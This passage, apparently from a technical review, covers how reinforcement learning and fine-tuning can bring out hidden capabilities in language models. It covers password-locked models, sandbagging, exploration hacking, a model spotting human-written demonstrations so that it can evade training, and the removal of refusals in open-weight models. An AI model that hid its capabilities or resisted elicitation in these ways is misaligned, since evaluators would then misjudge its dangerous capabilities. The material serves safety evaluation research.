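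Yue and colleagues (2025) reported curves that cross in this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models matched or beat them with many, according to the summary in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning stayed within what the base models could already produce.

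Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths* that lucky guesses can inflate a model's score when it gets many attempts. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind a sample of the base models' correct answers.

Cai and colleagues report newer figures for five open models, most of which had already undergone some post-training. The table shows the percentage of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 that each model solved before and after ordinary reinforcement learning.

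| Starting model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 24.0 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8 | 66.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3 | 46.2 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.2 | 12.4 | 73.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 13.4 | 78.2 | 84.2 |

The curves cross for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, but Qwen3-8B improved at both ends of the curve. Its pass@256 on the 2025 AIME problems tripled from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent. Across all five models and three test sets, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. So it did not usually widen the range of problems a model could solve, though it did not always narrow it.

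Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school-level word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. Its chance of getting at least one correct answer (pass@k) was 23.5 per cent with one attempt, 60 per cent with four and 91 per cent with 16.

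This fits the amplification view, but the test is easy because the untrained model already succeeded on nearly one attempt in four. Making a behaviour with that p certain takes only about 1.4 nats. Du and colleagues also selected problems that training had fixed, so the experiment can't show whether problems with a tiny p remain unsolved after training.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement came from formatting. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent. The share in the required format rose from 9.2 to 53.3 per cent, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Steering the original model's activations, without reinforcement learning, produced similar figures. After another 2,000 training steps, however, accuracy regardless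 of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. A judge that accepted only correctly formatted answers would therefore have recorded a low p at the start partly because the model rarely used that format.

### Problems unsolved in 1,024 attempts

A harder test is to find problems that a model never solves, train the model, and count how many it solves afterwards. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *MATH-Beyond*. They started with 53,682 competition problems and removed those with ambiguous answers or missing figures. They then kept the problems that one 7-billion-parameter model failed in all 16 attempts and that at least one of two much stronger models answered correctly. They drew 1,024 answers to each remaining problem from each of 21 open models. There were 181 problems for which at least one model got every answer wrong, including 41 that all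 11 of the models they classed as base models failed.

The main measure is the expansion rate, which takes the problems the starting model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts and gives the share that the trained model solves in the same number of attempts. Three models trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model solved 6, 9 and 11 of its 115 unsolved problems, or 5 to 10 per cent. A larger model, Skywork-OR1, solved 21 of the 99 problems its starting model had failed, or 21 per cent. Two Qwen3 models that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning solved 59 and 66 per cent of the problems their base versions had failed.

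The contrast suggests that small models can learn to solve most of these problems but rarely discover the solutions through reinforcement learning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that the training set-ups also differed in other ways. The starting models in the reinforcement-learning comparison were not strictly base models, since they had already learned from another model's reasoning.

Even the modest gains may partly be luck. If a problem's p is one in 1,024, a model will fail to solve it in 1,024 attempts 37 per cent of the time, and would then solve it in a second set of 1,024 attempts 63 per cent of the time. A model that training had not changed could therefore have a positive expansion rate.

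An automatic checker can also make a solvable problem look impossible by rejecting correct answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list seven ways this happens. For example, a checker may reject "5, 3, 4" because the answer key has "3, 4, 5", or miss a correct answer because it doesn't come after the word "Answer:". They therefore removed the kinds of question most likely to cause such errors.

### Training past a measured zero

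Sun and colleagues tried to train a skill that a model never showed in sampling. Some of their tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an assistant rather than a base model, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

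Ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it handled correctly. Partial scores rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs passing every test. They then switched back to the pass/fail reward, starting from a model that had gone through this warm-up. The model still passed less than 1 per cent of the time for about 450 steps, after which its success rate rose sharply, eventually to nearly 100 per cent.

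Each training step used 16 programs for each of 48 problems, or 768 programs in total. A success rate of one in 10,000 therefore gives one full success about every 13 steps, which is enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Partial credit serves the same purpose as the intermediate levels in multilevel splitting, because it lets training favour partly successful programs before any program fully succeeds.

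The method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems, where partial scores rose a little but the rate of full success stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues also tried to prepare the model for HAS by training it on other families. The model mastered HAS almost completely after practising on a family that involved matching patterns in the tape, but made little progress after practising on a family of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits. The benefit depended on whether the practice problems called for a similar approach to HAS.

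For a dangerous capability, p for the whole task may be a poor predictor of what training can bring out if that training rewards parts of the task. A developer could reward an agent for each stage of a simulated break-in, even if the agent had never completed the whole attack.

Cai and colleagues got past the model's unsolved problems by training it on a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find which problems the model solved rarely or never. They picked ten rarely solved and ten never solved, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions. They then ran GRPO on a mix of problems, including some the model could already solve.

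Across the five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Before training, the models left 538 test problems unsolved in 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before, so the total fell only to 350.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning alone can expand what a model can do, since the teacher supplied information about the missing solutions. Some of the 226 problems may also have gone unsolved at first by chance. Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason, solved only 16.7 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that many open base models solve nearly all of them in 1,024. If the test set-up cut off or misread answers, part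 of the gain may have come from shorter or better-formatted answers.

### Combining known skills

A model may fail at a task because it can't combine steps it performs well separately. Qu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by teaching models individual functions while withholding the combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings.

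Sun and colleagues found something similar in programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six kinds of simulation, including some with a rotating box, a moving box or gravity. Before training, the model almost never wrote a correct program for combinations of these features. After training, its success rate was 60 to 70 per cent on several combinations it had not practised. It stayed near zero on problems that required a new approach, such as finding a starting position that makes the ball's path repeat exactly.

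Learning to solve some problems can help a model solve others, because the same parameters produce every answer. Rewarding one answer therefore changes the probability of many that training never sampled.

Qu designed an experiment to distinguish skill at individual operations from success at combining them. It uses two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 12345 gives 23451, and applying G to that gives 53451. Each test problem is a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on F and G separately but never on a mixture. All three then performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts per problem.

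Qu gave all three the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. After 150 updates, the two Qwen models still scored zero, while Gemma averaged 48 per cent over three runs. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training began, and these few successes were enough to get learning started.

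If Gemma solved test problems at the same rate of 0.3 per cent, it would fail all 150 about 64 per cent of the time, so its score of zero is not surprising. Qu reports this check only for Gemma, so the Qwen models may also have had a small chance of success that training never happened to reward.

A model can also use a skill as part of a larger task when it fails to show that skill in isolation. Qu trained other versions of the models on F alone and then on 300 mixed problems. These versions scored between 0 and 1 per cent when asked to perform G by itself, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their success on the mixed problems from below 1 per cent to between 17 and 40 per cent. An evaluator who tested only the separate skills would have concluded that these models lacked G.

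### Reachability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, propose measuring directly how far training can take a model. They call this its reachability. For a saved version of a model θ, known as a checkpoint, and a training budget B,

Reach_B(θ) = the highest value of E[J(A_B(θ))] over all allowed training procedures A.

A_B(θ) is the model that procedure A produces within the budget, J is a model's score on the task, and E is the average over repeated training runs. The available improvement is Reach_B(θ) − J(θ). Reachability depends on the task, the budget and the procedures allowed. Nobody can try every procedure, and the average result of any one of them is only a lower bound on Reach_B(θ).

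Mao and colleagues took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained each for 500 steps on invented arithmetic word problems, sampling four answers per step. Three checkpoints started with 3.5 per cent of test questions correct, but training with a reward for correct answers improved them by different amounts. The checkpoint from after 462 billion tokens of pretraining reached 8.5 per cent in the best of four runs and 5.3 per cent on average. The one from after 839 billion tokens reached 55 per cent in its best run and 31.1 per cent on average. The third, from close to the end of pretraining, reached 90 per cent in its best run.

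Although these checkpoints had equal scores, the later one may have had a higher success probability p. The 3.5 per cent comes from greedy decoding, under which a model can score zero on a question it would often get right with sampling. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the checkpoints' full distributions of answers.

Another of their experiments does separate what a model samples from what it learns. They trained two checkpoints on the same recorded answers and rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pretraining stage, and the other from early in mid-training, a further stage on more selective and task-focused data. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With answers from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. Differences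 in sampling can't explain the later checkpoint's larger gains, because both learned from the same samples. However, the later checkpoint also started with a higher score, 13.5 per cent compared with 2.5.

### Rewards that carry no information

In that experiment, Mao and colleagues assigned rewards at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to earn a reward as a right one. They wanted to know what training can bring out when the reward contains no information about correctness. Any improvement then has to come from the model and the prompts.

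Random rewards push the model in random directions that average to zero for any given set of answers. But they still strengthen some of the behaviours the model samples, and the effects build up over a run. If the model already has a good way of answering, some runs will happen to strengthen it.

Mao and colleagues found that neither correct nor random rewards helped OLMo-2 with arithmetic early in pretraining. At the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 percentage points and random rewards by 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, because four of eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent. The effect of random rewards was unstable across 12 mid-training checkpoints, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

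The instruction in the prompt mattered even when the prompt contained no problem. Mao and colleagues took a late mid-training checkpoint that scored 20.5 per cent and trained it on random tokens in place of questions. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, 4 of 32 runs gained more than 10 percentage points and one reached 68.5 per cent, although the average fell slightly. When they removed the instruction, every run scored between 14.5 and 23 per cent at every test.

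Formatting also complicates these results. The main scoring rule accepted a correct number even without the requested answer line. Under this rule, 15 runs with random rewards in the main arithmetic experiments ended at 50 per cent or higher. Under a stricter rule that required the answer line, all 15 scored below 50 per cent and 11 scored zero. Some untrained models also answered correctly but then wrote another question, so the scorer read the wrong number. For one checkpoint of OLMo-3, a related model, cutting off the output after the first answer raised the score from 15.5 to 53 per cent.

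Models that improve under random-reward training may therefore already be able to solve the problems but present their answers badly. That would still be a latent capability, though less deeply hidden than the low starting scores suggest. Testing for dangerous capabilities this way would need many runs, since failure in one or two is only weak evidence that a capability is absent.

### What high, zero and equal success rates predict

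A measurable success rate is a good sign that training can make a behaviour more common. In Qu's experiment, nine of the 18 checkpoints solved at least one test problem before reinforcement learning, and all nine improved. Only one of the other nine did. Chen and colleagues' coverage theorem gives a related assurance for best-of-N sampling. But a high starting rate does not guarantee that any particular run will succeed. Mao and colleagues started four runs from one OLMo-2 checkpoint with a 19 per cent success rate. With correct rewards, one run reached 90.5 per cent, while the other three ended between 22.5 and 26.5 per cent.

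A measured zero is much weaker evidence, because training can draw far more samples than the test did. Even after 1,024 failures on a problem, p could be about 0.3 per cent (5.8 nats), and Sun and colleagues' training set-up sampled more than 1,024 programs every two steps. To predict whether pass/fail training will start to work, an evaluator would need to test the training problems with about as many samples as the training run will use. Even then, a zero would not rule out success from training that uses partial credit, related problems or worked solutions.

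Two models with the same average p can respond differently to training if one spreads its successes over more problems. In Qu's experiment, one version of Qwen2.5 solved 0.5 per cent of problems on a single attempt and another solved 4.6 per cent. With 64 attempts, the first solved 9.3 per cent and the second 7.3 per cent. The first was also better after reinforcement learning, at 39.9 per cent compared with 31.1. Qu also cites *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, in which Kang and colleagues (2025) found that models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning could end up worse after reinforcement learning. Pass@k with a large k predicted the final result much better.

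Similar starting scores can also have different causes. The OLMo-2 checkpoint that rose from 3.5 to 8.5 per cent on arithmetic started at 3.0 per cent on a task that involved looking up where invented people live, and reinforcement learning raised that score to 97.5 per cent. Choosing at random among the four cities in each question would have scored 25 per cent, so the initial 3 per cent suggests that the model was usually not giving a usable answer.

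Qu proposes a test that could separate some of these cases. An evaluator gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest, then repeats this with more or fewer steps. If one or two steps make success common, the model can do most of the task but rarely begins it correctly. If it still fails when given most of the solution, it probably lacks a skill needed for the later steps.

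## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden capabilities

An evaluator can train a model to find out what training brings out, instead of predicting it. If the model scores badly on a task, the evaluator fine-tunes it on similar tasks and tests it again. A large rise in its score after a little training suggests that the model already had most of the capability. Developers have already used this method to test for dangerous capabilities.

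### The procedure

Evaluators usually start from a proxy, such as finding mistakes in harmless laboratory protocols, because they can't safely test the dangerous task itself. They then take four steps:

1. Divide the problems into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Choose the training signal. Worked demonstrations allow supervised fine-tuning, and a reliable way of scoring answers allows reinforcement learning.
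3. Train the model, check its validation score at intervals, and stop when that score no longer improves.
4. Run the version with the best validation score on the test set, and compare it with the untrained model using the same tools and prompts.

If test problems leak into the training set, the model may memorise the answers. The separate validation set is for choosing among saved versions of the model, because an evaluator who picks the best of 20 versions by their test scores will partly be picking the luckiest one.

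The choice of training signal matters most for rare behaviours. Supervised fine-tuning lowers

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where π is the model and yᵢ is the demonstrated answer to problem xᵢ. A demonstration to which the model gives almost no probability has a high loss, so it changes the parameters a good deal. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore bring out behaviours too rare for reinforcement learning to find by sampling, but only if somebody can supply the answers.

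### Locking a capability behind a password

It is hard to check whether fine-tuning finds everything a model can do, since nobody knows the full capabilities of an ordinary model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this by deliberately hiding capabilities in models. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. They tried to restore the model's performance without the password, then compared the result with its performance with the password.

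To make a locked model for programming, they took strong answers from Deepseek-7B-Coder after some extra training. The weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, which they had trained to imitate the strong answers so that it would at least attempt the problems. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder on both sets, pairing strong answers with prompts that had the password before and after the question, and weak answers with prompts that had no password.

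They did much the same for competition mathematics, the MMLU exam questions and code critiques, in which the model has to explain what is wrong with a program. For each task, they used 10 per cent of the problems to train the weak model, 40 per cent to create the lock, 30 per cent to try to break it and 20 per cent for scoring.

A password-locked model is an extreme example of how the success probability p can depend on the prompt. With the same parameters, p is high when the prompt includes the password and low when it doesn't.

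### What a few demonstrations recovered

Fine-tuning removed the locks easily. On the three tasks that call for long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

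With good demonstrations, the models came close to their performance with the password on every task except code critiques. The strong critiques came from a model trained further on preferences between answers, which gave better results than imitating the reference critiques. Using that model's own critiques as demonstrations almost closed the gap.

Models unlocked with demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B itself but often far worse than they did with the password, and more examples did not close that gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had also fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to test it for weapons-related and cyber capabilities. That test may have underestimated Claude 3 if it could do better than the earlier model.

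Training on one subject also unlocked others. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one category of problem worked as well as 512 from the full range. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations for either task improved the other. The effect was less even across MMLU subjects, and weak when the demonstrations came from a kind of problem that had not been used in the locking. So an evaluator can't assume that unlocking a harmless skill will unlock everything else.

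Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own answers. This slightly raised performance on two of the four tasks, even though the demonstrations were no better than what the locked models already produced. Some of the recovery in such experiments may therefore occur because fine-tuning disrupts a fragile lock.

To see whether the fragility came from adding the lock late, they trained small transformers on sequences of simple functions, some with the lock from the start of training and others with it added afterwards. Those locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

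### When there are rewards but no demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models using only a score for each answer. In expert iteration, they had the model answer 640 problems, kept the best 64 answers, fine-tuned the model on those and repeated the cycle 50 times. They also used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.

Repeated rounds of either method recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which hardly ever solves such problems. A model locked to produce random tokens did not recover at all. These failures fit the pattern in the previous section, where reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to get started.

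Expert iteration also dilutes rare successes. If only one of the 640 answers in a round succeeds and 64 are kept for training, the other 63 are failures chosen at random, so the training signal is weak.

A short period of supervised fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning, often reached high performance in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that hidden capabilities may be harder to elicit in real cases than in their experiments. They trained the strong behaviour directly into their models, which may have made it unusually easy to elicit. They also trained the weak model to imitate good answers, so reinforcement learning started from serious attempts at the task.

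### Locks that are harder to break

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made locked models whose hidden capabilities were harder to recover. They used circuit breaking, a form of training that changes a model's internal representations as well as its answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques still recovered the hidden capability from both ordinary locked models and circuit-broken ones, but activation steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

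Prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that it partly recovers a password-locked capability without demonstrations or training. The study uses the prefilled model as a stand-in for an honest one and compares it with the original to find the internal components that behave differently. Supplying the password would give a cleaner comparison, but an evaluator who knew the password would not need an elicitation method.

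If fine-tuning on one demonstration unlocks a hidden capability, the result may be due more to a weak lock than to the power of fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier locked models, which were easily unlocked by prompting and further training. The training that hides a capability can also erase it, in which case evaluators will be looking for something that is no longer there. With password-locked models, experimenters can check for this by entering the password and seeing whether the capability is intact.

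*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that a skill may be harder to unlock in a model that hides it for its own reasons than in one that hides it because of a fixed trigger.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its largest open model at the time. A company can add safeguards to a model it serves itself, but anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

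They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks.

For biology, they continued with reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser. The training data included public and internal biology questions and a set made for the model's weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory protocols. They made that set by having OpenAI's o3 model insert mistakes into protocols from the internet.

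For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or website to find a hidden string of text. They used the public benchmark Cybench as the validation set for deciding when to stop, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. Many of the challenges have published solutions, so they blocked the websites that carried them.

The biology training had a large effect. The released model scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer, while the trained model passed the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI rated below its High threshold, on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies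 biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

The hacking training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of the model failed in the simulated networks unless it had hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of the failures involved general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches. Fine-tuning on successful transcripts from a stronger model added at most four percentage points, as did letting the model choose between several next steps.

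Wallace and colleagues also extrapolated the curve of success against number of attempts, and estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own machine, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI published the weights. It also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The other models had not received the same hostile training, so the comparison probably understated what they could do.

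The weakest part of this evidence is the claim to have found the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say that their hacking data contained no real zero-day exploits and that their software for running the model was basic. They had also removed some dangerous biology from the pretraining data, and putting it back might have added more capability than reinforcement learning did. But in their comparison, o4-mini performed similarly on biology despite being trained on about twice as much biology-related text, which suggests that this effect would be small.

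Several projects build on this kind of test. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) simulates OpenAI's biology set-up to study whether a model could resist the training. *TamperBench* (2026) compares models using a common set of attacks, and measures both harmfulness and general ability after each one. Both measurements are necessary because training can remove a model's refusals while damaging its skills, so that it is willing to help but of little use.

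In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidance from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that capability thresholds should be more cautious for open models because a developer can neither monitor their use nor recall them. They add that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune. But one capable group is enough, because it can share the altered model with everyone else.

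### When the result bounds the risk

A developer often wants a test like this to give an upper limit on what the model can do, not just a list of what it did. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what has to be true for fine-tuning to provide that limit. Redwood is a non-profit that works on the risks of AI systems that might act against their developers.

To test for misuse, the developer's testers have to be at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try. This standard is harder to meet for open models, because the testers have to match the whole research community, whose methods keep improving. A company that keeps the weights private can repeat the test as methods advance, but OpenAI's 2025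 test of gpt-oss had to cover every later use of the weights, including by people with training techniques from 2026 and beyond.

If the worry is that the model itself is underperforming, fine-tuning gives a limit only if three conditions hold:

- If the model underperforms on the test problems, it also underperforms on the training problems.
- The training signal penalises underperformance.
- The training actually removes the behaviour that it penalises.

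The most obvious way to meet the first condition is to split one pool of problems at random. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the others. If the model holds back on only one task, such as secretly cooperating with another AI system, that task has an even chance of falling in the test half. The model is then never trained on it, and a low score would wrongly suggest that the model couldn't do it. Larger samples reduce the problem, but there may not be many suitable tasks.

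A developer might also deliberately separate the training and test sets, so that training can't simply teach the tested skill. This separation makes it easier for a model to behave differently on each set.

The second condition fails when the model can do better than its human teachers. Training on human demonstrations then pulls its performance down towards the human level, and human graders may not recognise its best work. This can happen well before a model is better than people at everything. Redwood notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so imitating people may teach an agent a strategy that suits it less well.

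Training on written demonstrations can also fail because a model may be able to recognise text it did not write. It could then imitate the demonstrations well during training and still do badly when writing by itself. One remedy is to splice human-written passages into the model's own answers at irregular points, so that it can't predict which kind of text comes next.

Redwood is fairly optimistic about the third condition. "Do not hold back" is a simple rule, and training can probably teach it with few examples, just as it can remove refusals with few. The results from password-locked models support this view. But training may still miss rare lapses because they add little to the average loss, and a single lapse matters if one success would be dangerous.

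Experiments on locked models can't settle whether fine-tuning is a reliable test for hidden capabilities, because these models all underperform by design. The experiments also only show that training can recover a capability the experimenters have already seen. They couldn't build the same test for a skill that nobody knew how to bring out.

### Taught or uncovered

When a model succeeds after training, it may have learned the skill from the training. If a model can translate French words after being fine-tuned on a French dictionary, that does not reveal a hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction for prompts, saying that a model has a capability if a prompt can elicit it without supplying the skill. Their locked models largely avoid the problem with fine-tuning, because the experimenters know that the capability is already there.

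Fine-tuning with rewards instead of demonstrations still leaves it unclear whether training taught the model a behaviour or drew out one it already had. Li and Liu point out that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour the model would not have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its original state may only amplify what it could already do. We therefore can't assume that either method always adds new behaviour.

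Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in OpenAI's biology results partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater biological skill. They can partly separate the two because they also tested a version trained only to comply. The difference between the released model and that version mostly reflects refusal, and any further gain comes from the biology training, the browser or both.

The distinction between teaching a model a skill and revealing a hidden one hardly matters for open weights, since an attacker could teach the model as easily as OpenAI could. It matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know whether a model might already have a skill that doesn't appear in ordinary use. Without the distinction, that developer could wrongly conclude that every skill the model can be trained to perform was already there.

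Evaluators can test whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it in a few ways. If one demonstration unlocks a wide range of problems, the model probably had the skill already, because one example can't contain all the answers. If progress is slow and limited to problems like those in the training set, teaching is more likely. Evaluators can also give the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the skill. If both models improve equally, the training supplied it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives a formal measure of how much a model has absorbed from its training data.

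### Using tampering to anticipate other attacks

Fine-tuning can also help test models that only the company can train. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), including researchers from AISI, asked in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* whether altering a model's weights or activations reveals how it would respond to new kinds of prompt.

The researchers applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Including versions saved at different stages and one model from another group, they had 65 models that were supposed to have lost dangerous biological knowledge. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five methods that search for effective prompts and six that tamper with the model. The tampering methods included disturbing the model's activations, deleting some of its parameters,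 and fine-tuning it on either biology papers or ordinary encyclopedia text.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP-Bio for the original model and the best versions from three of the methods. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
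| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The first two unlearned models looked almost safe when prompted, but tampering with them through fine-tuning showed that they weren't. The fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step with 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Some of this gain may be new knowledge, since the examples were biology papers, but 64 of them could hardly contain the answers to a whole exam. The method in the last row resisted tampering better, but its models had trouble writing fluently, so they had less capability left to recover.

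On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then used a private AISI attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. An evaluator could therefore use the fine-tuned score as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve.

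The milder methods, deleting parameters and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, were more useful for prediction. Their effects correlated with the success of the prompt attacks, though less strongly with AISI's. Che and colleagues also tried to predict a model's worst result under prompting from its results under four other attacks. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when those four could include tampering attacks.

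This pattern has exceptions. AISI's attack beat fine-tuning on five models, and on the original Llama the best prompt attack scored 75 per cent against 71 for tampering. All 65 models also came from the same 8-billion-parameter parent, and they were missing knowledge that somebody had tried to remove. A model that fails at a long hacking task because it lacks skill could respond quite differently.

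### Probability and fine-tuning compared

Sampling and fine-tuning can give very different results on password-locked models. A locked model may almost never succeed without its password, so sampling from it would suggest that the capability is very hard to elicit, yet fine-tuning on one demonstration can bring it out. An evaluator with a copy of the model from before it was locked could avoid this mistake by measuring the success probability on that copy. Fine-tuning works without the earlier copy, but it needs either good demonstrations or a judge and a few successes to start from.

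| | Base-model success probability | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Samples from the base model; some methods for rare events also need its token probabilities or activations | Permission to train the model, either through its weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Cost | About 1/p attempts with plain sampling, so very high for rare behaviours and long tasks | From a few examples and 16 training steps to more than a million dollars of computing |
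| Direction of error | Too low if the prompt is poor or the judge misses successes; too high if the judge accepts failures | Too low if the data or training are poor; too high, as a measure of what the model already had, if training taught the skill |
| Dependence on good demonstrations | None for plain sampling, though examples help in writing prompts | High for supervised training; reinforcement learning needs a good judge and occasional successes instead |
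| What a negative result proves | After n failures, p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, for that prompt and sampling rule, if the judge misses no successes | That this training, with this data and budget, did not bring the behaviour out |

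## Counting the information needed to elicit a capability

One way to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill or uncovered one it already had is to count, in bits, how much useful information the model took from the fine-tuning data. A model that already has the skill only needs to learn that the task calls for it, while a model without it has to learn the skill itself. The count also helps indicate who could elicit the capability, since someone with little data and computing power can supply a few bits but perhaps not a few million.

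### Sending answers instead of a model

The count relies on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, an efficient code can send that answer in −log₂ p bits to anyone who has the same model. An answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. This code length is the loss that supervised fine-tuning lowers, measured in bits.

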